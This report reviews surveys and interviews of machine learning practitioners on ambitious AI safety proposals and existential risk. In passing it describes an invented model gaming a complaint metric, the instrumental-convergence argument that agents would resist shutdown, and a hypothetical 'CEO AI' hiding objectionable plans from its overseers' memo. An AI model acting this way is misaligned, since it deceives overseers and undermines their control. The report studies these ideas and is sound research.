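# How machine learning practitioners judge ambitious AI safety proposals

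## Who is judging, and what they are asked to judge

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of this work deals with faults in products already on sale, such as a chatbot that invents facts. More ambitious work looks for plans that would keep AI systems safe even if they became far more capable than today's. Supporters of these plans often cite existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Many people who build and study machine learning systems (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) doubt the larger claims behind these plans, or accept the claims but doubt the plans. Their opinion matters because they would have to do much of the work, and because journalists and policymakers cite it as expert evidence.

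### Practitioners

In this report, a practitioner is anyone who builds, trains or studies machine learning systems for a living. Practitioners have very different jobs. Academic researchers, for example, work in universities and research institutes, and their careers depend on getting papers accepted at a few large conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML.

Engineers and researchers in ordinary firms, such as banks, retailers and software houses, mostly put learned models into products. Many never train a large model from scratch, but download an existing one, adjust it and connect it to the rest of their software. They are probably the largest group. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. The number of postings doesn't equal the number of people, and the count covers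 every kind of employer, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the number of respondents in the largest survey of the field.

Staff of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They see new systems before anyone else, and many of them stand to gain if those systems sell.

Safety specialists work full time on preventing harm from AI. Some are academics, and others work for non-profit organisations or frontier companies, so this group overlaps with the others. It is small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Most specialists chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, so they are well informed but unrepresentative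 of the profession.

### Why most studies reach authors

Nobody keeps a list of the world's machine learning practitioners, so researchers who want to survey them have to start from public records such as papers, which carry names and often e-mail addresses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues. They found working addresses for 18,459 people and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead used arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers before or without peer review. They chose it partly because researchers in companies also use it, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

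Low response rates are a second filter on whose views the surveys capture. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. If people who worry about AI are more or less likely to respond than others, the results will be skewed by non-response bias. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by describing the topic only vaguely in the invitation and offering $50 for a reply.

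Smaller studies designed to compare the groups have too few respondents. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, e-mailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 answers. Field reports separate average scores for academics, industry staff and safety researchers. The industry averages all match whole-number totals divided by 14, and the safety researchers' averages match totals divided by 7, so each group contains only a handful of people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

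Surveys of authors miss practitioners who have never published, such as an engineer at an insurance company, and finding these people by other means is slow. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, looked for them on Hugging Face, the largest public library of pre-trained models. They selected paying users and members of sizeable companies and non-profits, then searched those users' personal websites for e-mail addresses. They wrote to 667 people and interviewed 13. They also interviewed five people from their own contacts, then dropped two unhelpful interviews, which left 16 to analyse.

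In those interviews, Gao and colleagues opened with a broad question about "AI safety", which the engineers took to mean faults they met at work. One talked about privacy and whether the source documents supported a model's answers. Another checked that answers were not offensive and did not break local law. When a conversation drifted towards superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered it back to technical failures. The study is therefore good evidence of what engineers first think of when they hear "AI safety", but it offers almost no evidence of what they think about existential risk.

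Staff at frontier AI companies are even harder to observe. Some publish and so appear in the author surveys, but none of these studies reports their answers separately. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to get worse as research moves into companies with reasons to keep it secret.

### The proposals

"Ambitious safety proposals" covers a wide range of plans, and a practitioner may respect one and dismiss another. Four of them show the range.

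A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring a guarantee of this kind from developers of powerful AI. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Where a full proof is out of reach, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They argue against relying on tests because testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Their example is ChatGPT, whose precautions users got round within a day of release, despite months of evaluation.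 The proposal requires a great deal of formal definition. For example, proving that a system will never harm a person requires defining "harm" and "cause" mathematically and then modelling which actions lead to harm.

Full reverse engineering of neural networks aims at understanding instead of proof. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and programmers can't tell what they do by reading them. Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by examining these internal workings, usually one small piece at a time. Full reverse engineering would translate the entire network into a description that people can follow, so that an inspector could look for a dangerous goal directly instead of waiting for the behaviour it causes.

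Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI systems' work on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. It fails when the answer is a huge program or a proof that would take a specialist months to read. Proposed methods include training one model to point out errors in another's work, having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and splitting a large task into parts small enough for a person to check.

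A coordinated slowdown of frontier development is a political proposal in which companies and governments would agree to build more capable systems more slowly, or to stop for a time, so that safety research could catch up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publicly called for this sort of agreement in its 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a rival. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress they would prefer, the researchers were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Respondents therefore did not have to consider whether coordination was achievable, which is the hardest part of the proposal, and someone who chose "slower" may still think a real agreement is hopeless.

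### Four separate judgements

A practitioner who is "sceptical of AI safety" may believe that there is no problem, that the problem is real but minor, that work on it today is premature, or only that one particular plan would fail. These judgements call for different evidence.

Grace and colleagues came close to separating these questions. They gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want. Russell argues that an advanced AI system would carry out people's instructions to the letter, even where these differ from what people really want. They then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is. The answers did not vary together, which is a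 good reason to keep the questions separate.

The survey did not ask whether any given proposal would work. It did ask how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", which it defined as ranging from interpretability and formal verification to research on existential risk and policy work. For some respondents, the list also included reducing bias. A person who wants more work on biased models and a person who wants mathematical proofs about superhuman ones could both answer "much more". Field's questionnaire has a similar gap. It asks whether artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to worry about, and whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The closest it comes to a remedy is the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, which is a reason to think no elaborate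 proposal is necessary.

Marta, an invented respondent who builds models for a telephone company, shows how the judgements can differ. Her team once rewarded a customer service model for reducing complaints, and the model learned to make the complaint form hard to find. When she is asked in a survey whether AI systems may pursue what people specified instead of what they meant, she says yes because she has seen it happen. She also calls the problem important, since a more capable system with a more important task could do far greater damage.

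She says no to the survey's next question, whether people should work now on aligning systems much more capable than today's. She expects those systems to be built so differently that present methods will not carry over, and she would rather see the money spent on failures that her colleagues can reproduce. She also says no to the question about formal guarantees, because she cannot imagine anyone writing a mathematical specification of a satisfied customer, let alone of an unharmed society. A journalist would count her among the worried experts after seeing only her first two answers, but would call her a sceptic after seeing only these two.

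She has different reasons for her last two answers, so an advocate would have to respond to each differently. Better evidence that methods tested on current models carry over to later ones might change her mind about working now, but it wouldn't address her objection to formal guarantees. Rejecting formal guarantees also doesn't commit her to rejecting the other proposals. For example, she might support a slowdown because she trusts none of the technical plans.

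### Engineering and philosophy

Marta trusts evidence from failures she has seen. Others think we can learn something reliable by reasoning about systems nobody has built yet. Much of the disagreement over ambitious proposals comes from this difference. In *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022), a machine learning researcher, calls the first the engineering approach and the second the philosophy approach. He entered the field in 2011 and started out mostly on the engineering side.

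People who take the engineering approach start with existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor now but likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach start from the extreme case of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be absurd for current ones. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which pursues it so effectively that it consumes everything else, including people.

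Engineers and philosophers, in Steinhardt's sense, both think misaligned objectives are a real problem and likely to get worse, but for different reasons. The engineer believes it because of cases like Facebook's recommender system, and the philosopher because of general arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher is also more confident of it and thinks the outcome could threaten humanity's existence. Both agree that systems must cope with situations unlike their training data, but they disagree about which situations matter. The engineer thinks of self-driving cars, while the philosopher tends to expect more data to solve that problem and worries about settings where people could not supply the right data even in principle.

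In Steinhardt's experience, strong adherents of the engineering and philosophy approaches have little patience with each other. Engineers find philosophy confused and ungrounded, while philosophers find most engineering work irrelevant to long-term safety. Steinhardt puts the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for philosophy at about 0%, though this is one insider's impression.

Steinhardt thinks neither approach is good enough. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as developers made them larger, so engineers should expect future failures that no present system shows. Thought experiments are one of the few ways to look for those failures. Steinhardt also argues, against the philosophers, that we can learn a surprising amount about later systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones. Marta's case for waiting depends on denying this second claim.

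The two approaches divide most sharply over instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. For example, one AI agent might keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees while another trades shares. Neither can pursue its goal once somebody switches it off, so each has a reason to prevent that if it can plan far enough ahead. This requires no survival instinct or ill will towards people. Steve Omohundro, later one of Dalrymple's co-authors, set out an early version of the argument in 2008, long before anyone could have tested it on a capable system. The argument depends very little on how the agent works, which makes it powerful to people who take the philosophy approach and suspect to those who take the engineering approach. The engineering group wants to know which real system plans that far ahead and how its training gave it a lasting goal.

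## What large surveys of AI researchers found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016 and reported the results of three rounds. Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compare them with the 2016 survey. The main questions stayed nearly the same, so the results show how opinion changed over seven years. The latest reported answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released.

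The 2022 survey went only to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 of them replied. The 2023 survey added four more venues and got 2,778 replies. In 2023, the NeurIPS and ICML authors answered much like the other respondents, so the added venues probably don't explain the changes between the two years.

### Opinion from 2016 to 2023

The most quoted result comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys, so at least half the respondents in each gave it 5% or more.

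The average estimate was higher than the median because a minority gave much larger numbers, but it fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell during the year in which two widely signed open letters brought the danger to public attention.

Many respondents had both high hopes and serious fears about AI. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

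| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for more safety research rose by about 20 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase coming before 2023. The 2016 figure is based on only 167 answers, but the rise is too large to attribute to chance. In 2023, half of the respondents were given examples of safety research that included work on biased AI, and they answered no differently from the rest.

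Researchers were also fairly receptive to Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field (41% and 13%, respectively), and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In aggregate, published researchers held a view close to that of Marta, the invented engineer who accepted the problem but wanted to wait.

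Some of the other answers suggest why respondents might wait. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits that people associate with danger. The median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except "take actions to attain power", which instrumental convergence predicts and on which many arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend. Respondents doubted this trait more than any other, although they disagreed widely about it.

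Respondents were undecided about recursive self-improvement. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. A researcher who expects decades between human-level and vastly superhuman AI has less reason to want a complete safety plan in advance.

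Respondents expected little from interpretability in the short term. Sixty-one percent saw at most a 40% chance that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. A researcher could conclude from this either that interpretability needs far more money or that full reverse engineering of neural networks is unrealistic.

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Some of them must also be among the 54% who called Russell's problem important, since both groups are majorities of the same population. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind when they answered the question about misunderstandings. Someone can believe that most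 people's fears come from films and still believe that a real problem exists.

Opinion on a slowdown was almost evenly divided. When asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Respondents supported safety research far more than a slowdown, the one ambitious proposal that would have delayed their own work.

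### The London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London designed their 2024 survey to avoid forecasts. Respondents answered its central question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words.

The team received 3,718 answers to the question. Topic-modelling software failed to sort them usefully, so the researchers read the answers and gave each one up to three labels. The most common worries were deliberate malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, accounted for 5.1%. The label "alignment and control" applied to 4.0% of answers and "existential risk" to 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. One respondent wrote of being afraid of what people do with "way more 'stupid' AI", not of a rogue superintelligence.

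These percentages depend partly on how finely the team divided the subject. Several of its 51 labels cover fears related to alignment and existential risk: "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%, with one example warning that AGI is coming before we are ready) and human "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to alignment and existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could carry several labels. Combining labels raises the share for everyday worries even more, with malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together accounting for nearly a quarter of answers.

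Like the AI Impacts respondents, those in the London survey were optimistic overall. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although each respondent decided what "AGI" meant. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

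### How a 5% risk and a 3% worry fit together

Journalists and advocates have used these two surveys against each other. They can cite the median of 5% as evidence that researchers fear extinction, or the 3.4% as evidence that they don't. Both figures can be accurate, because researchers were asked for a probability in the first case and a single priority in the second.

A group of researchers can give a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction from AI, yet rarely name extinction as their greatest worry, without anyone contradicting themselves. In a hypothetical group of 100, thirty put the chance at 1%, thirty at 5% and forty at 10%, so the median is 5%. All 100 also think it practically certain that criminals will use AI for fraud and that governments will use it for propaganda. When asked what worries them most, 97 name a harm they expect to see or have already seen, and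 three name extinction.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives direct evidence for this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. When asked to compare worries, the AI Impacts sample thus produced much the same ordering as the London team found a year later.

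An advocate of ambitious safety work could reply that the 97 researchers have their priorities wrong, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, which is far worse than any plausible amount of fraud. That may be a good argument about what people should worry about, but few people decide what to worry about this way. Some of the 97 may think extinction is too distant to worry about yet, or may not know what anyone could do about it. Others may have written 5% only because they couldn't rule extinction out. The low figure in the London survey is a reason to suspect that many researchers aren't confident in their 5% estimates.

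In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the London team answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show that researchers are unconcerned, because the 3.4% leaves out anyone whose second-greatest worry is extinction.

### The dispute over wording

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey on principle. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, whereas experience with other technologies suggests that the people closest to the work are the most uncertain about it. In their view, a single number hides that uncertainty and leaves no room for someone who thinks about risk differently. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey series.

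Other critics had made related complaints soon after the 2023 results came out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly disliked the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, since some researchers doubt it will.

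This objection weakens the best-known figure. A person who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 2.5%. But AI Impacts also asked about extinction without assuming that such machines will exist. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

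Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained that the survey promoted speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and without saying what the imagined AI could do or when. Van Erven thinks this vagueness distracts from more urgent problems.

The three versions of the extinction question allow a partial test of this complaint. One asked about the catastrophe resulting from any future AI advances, and the median answer was 5%. Another named a general mechanism, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so the answers are inconsistent only as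 a group. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine. If so, describing the mechanism in detail, as van Erven would prefer, might raise the estimates further even though the danger was no greater.

Van Erven's complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the answers can be used. Someone whose 5% estimate mostly reflects the risk of dictators with AI weapons has little use for a proof that a system obeys its specification, while someone who fears a system that disobeys everybody might want one. The survey combines their answers. Katja Grace, who leads the series, concedes part of this in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. Grace writes that it isn't clear what extremely bad outcomes the respondents have in mind, that some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading summary.

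Framing had a larger effect on the dates in the AI Impacts survey. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone had a given probability of happening, such as 50%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The gap was even larger when Grace and colleagues asked about two events that seem nearly identical. The 50% date was 2047 for the automation of all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations.

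Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates without AI expertise to estimate existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. An effect of that size would reduce an estimate of 5% to roughly 1 in 20 million.

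Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something so small. A person who thinks the risk is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0 or 1. People who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, although one would expect them to have corrected a simple misunderstanding of percentages. These arguments are persuasive against the idea that respondents merely rounded up, but less so against the possibility that 5% is a conventional way to write "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". Nobody has repeated the lightning experiment on AI researchers, which would be the obvious way to find out.

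Grace answers the London team's more basic objection, that researchers can't forecast such things, by saying that researchers' guesses are useful even if they are unreliable. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey showed this to be false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anybody writes it down. Both sides can be right, because the 5% figure is good evidence that the field isn't sure AI is safe but poor evidence of the actual risk.

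### The dispute over who answered

Grace thinks the London survey has the weaker sample. The response rates of 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 7.6% for the London survey include people who started but did not finish. About 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted finished, compared with 5.3% in London. O'Donovan and colleagues then excluded a fifth of the completed London questionnaires because they had no recorded consent. They sent two reminders and did not pay participants, whereas AI Impacts offered money, announced its survey in advance and sent many reminders.

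Neither rate is unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A low rate distorts the results only if nonrespondents hold different views from respondents.

In 2023, 58% of the AI Impacts respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of the nonrespondents, who made up 85% of those contacted, would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5%. A modest response bias would therefore be enough to change the headline result, but the bias would have to be enormous for hardly anybody to share the concern. Even if just one in ten nonrespondents would have given 5% or more, about 17% of everyone contacted would hold that view.

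The most obvious possible bias is that worried people are more likely to reply. Grace thinks safety researchers probably do respond more often, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The best check is to look at respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so safety enthusiasts did not create the result.

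That check can't detect people who stay away because they dislike the questions. Dietterich, for example, read the survey and declined to take it. Grace reports that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that many of them had probably not yet reached the page that mentions extinction. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two of them included objections to the likely consequences of such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common any reason was.

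Other invited researchers never open the survey e-mail. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores strangers who ask her to do more work, and guessed that respondents are more junior as a result. Seniority made little difference to the 2023 estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so having more junior respondents probably matters less than it seems. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might well have given more weight to discrimination and other present harms.

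AI Impacts looked up people who had not replied to measure some of the ways they differed from those who had. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, which limits the effect on the results. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Respondents in a balanced sample might therefore have been slightly more worried overall.

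O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to answer their survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but they report no comparable check. It is therefore hard to say whether the true share who worry most about existential risk is 2% or 6%, though 40% is much less plausible. The likely errors in each survey are too small to overturn its main finding, but too large for its results to be accurate to a decimal place.

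### Surveys with other questions

Several smaller surveys had already produced different numbers. Grace and colleagues list a 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors whose median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In 2022, another team surveyed 327 computational linguistics researchers, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is close to the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance in 2023, although calling a catastrophe plausible is a much weaker claim than giving it a 10% chance. Across all these questions, a large minority of published researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and the size of that minority depends on how the question is worded.

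The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) invited its whole community to answer a survey for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people did. According to The Decoder, 67% of them were academics and 53% were based in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power.

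The 76% in the AAAI survey may still expect AGI to come from some other method, so their answer doesn't mean they are unconcerned about it, and they need not disagree with the 51% in London who called AGI inevitable. The AAAI result does suggest an objection to safety proposals that depend on the details of today's models. If today's methods will not lead to AGI, those techniques may not apply to the systems they are meant to protect people from. In the same survey, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, so most of those who doubted today's methods still cared about safety in a broad sense.

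Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI, with a response rate of about 8%. They asked about AI's risks and benefits, rather than for probabilities or predictions, and used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group of scientists (40.9%) was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scientists were also more often positive about AI (20.6%, compared with 4.4% of the public) and less often sceptical of it (9.5%, compared with 25.3%).

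The ambivalent group helps explain why the other surveys look contradictory. Its members could truthfully tell a pollster that AI will do more good than harm, that society should spend more on safety, and that a terrible outcome is possible. A newspaper could present them as enthusiasts or alarmists by quoting only one of these answers.

### The picture in late 2026

All these answers are now old for a field that changes so quickly. As Tech Brew (2025) noted, the London team finished its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Researchers who replied in 2023 or 2024 had not seen AI systems do long pieces of work on their own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded in October that AI experts had forecast too little progress, so many of the researchers surveyed have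 probably changed their minds about how soon very capable systems will arrive, though not necessarily about the danger.

AI Impacts collected answers in 2024 that could show whether views had begun to change. In October 2025 Grace described those results as "coming soon", but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The 2023 round is therefore the latest in the series with published figures.

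*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but the difference is weak evidence of a shift in opinion unless we know who ran the new survey, how they chose the researchers and what they asked. A poll of people at a safety workshop could have found the same majority in 2023. The wording of the question could also affect the result, since many people would accept a slowdown that binds every company but reject one that binds only their own.

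Surveys of paper authors barely reach staff at frontier companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of these staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. At least that many employees therefore want the option of slowing down, though signing doesn't commit them to using it. The share of the workforce that agrees is unknown, because nobody recorded how many people read the statement and decided not to sign.

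A panel that questions the same people repeatedly is better for tracking changes of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has run one since 2025 with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returned to a question from the opening round for the first time. Because the panel is fixed, a shift in the answers can't result from inviting different people, though it can result from some members dropping out. But its experts are selected, so the panel can't replace a broad survey of researchers, let alone one of working engineers.

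## What interviews and reading experiments found

Large surveys show how many researchers hold a view, but not why. Several smaller studies collected researchers' reasons or tested whether an argument could change their minds. Most participants were academics or conference authors, so these studies also reveal little about working engineers.

### The objections researchers raised

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and five came from recommendations. The invitation offered money and did not mention AI safety, which should have limited how many safety enthusiasts volunteered. But Gates recalls that usually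 fewer than 5% of those invited agreed, and thinks this tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people with spare time. About two-thirds of the interviewees worked in universities, and 38 were PhD students.

Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to replace people in all current jobs, including running a company or doing science. Gates then described a hypothetical "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to fully express such wishes in mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the system may pursue something slightly different. Gates asked whether it was valid to argue that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

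The second argument applies instrumental convergence to the CEO AI, which notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval, and they decide by reading a one-page memo, it can do better by leaving out whatever would make them object.

Each argument won over 55 of the 97 researchers, at least for part of the conversation. Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the transcripts with Gates, counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. But 58 people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions within an hour, and a survey would have recorded only one.

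Many who rejected the first argument expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work. Some thought that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that nobody would give a powerful system such a careless objective. Others said that people have alignment problems too, or that a system can be safe enough without being perfectly aligned. The main objections to the second argument were that designers would choose a better objective and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

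Most of these researchers expected somebody to notice and fix a badly specified system before it did harm, though they did not dispute that it could do harm. Their expectation is a prediction about companies as much as about machines. Advocates would therefore address the disagreement better with evidence about how developers test and supervise their systems than with a more careful proof that misspecified goals are dangerous.

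Another 17 researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 said other large-scale risks to humanity are worse. This fits the London survey, in which misuse was a far more common worry than loss of control.

Whether researchers expected AGI also mattered. Three-quarters said at some point that it would happen, but only about a third of these mentioned a date within fifty years. Those who thought it would never arrive most often said they couldn't see a route to it from the AI of early 2022, before ChatGPT. Gates concluded in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that believing AGI will come is close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. But many who expected AGI still rejected at least one of the arguments.

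### Nine objections in a questionnaire

Field based survey questions on transcripts of 42 of the Gates interviews. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, then reworded the nine leading ones as statements. Some favour the safety case and others oppose it. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
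|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
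| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Of the groups surveyed, industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated and least that safety work wastes time. Even the safety researchers were slightly less enthusiastic about safety work. These answers make sense together if people in industry take "safety work" to mean making products reliable, as the engineers in Gao and colleagues' interviews did. Marta, the invented engineer at the telephone company, would probably answer the same way.

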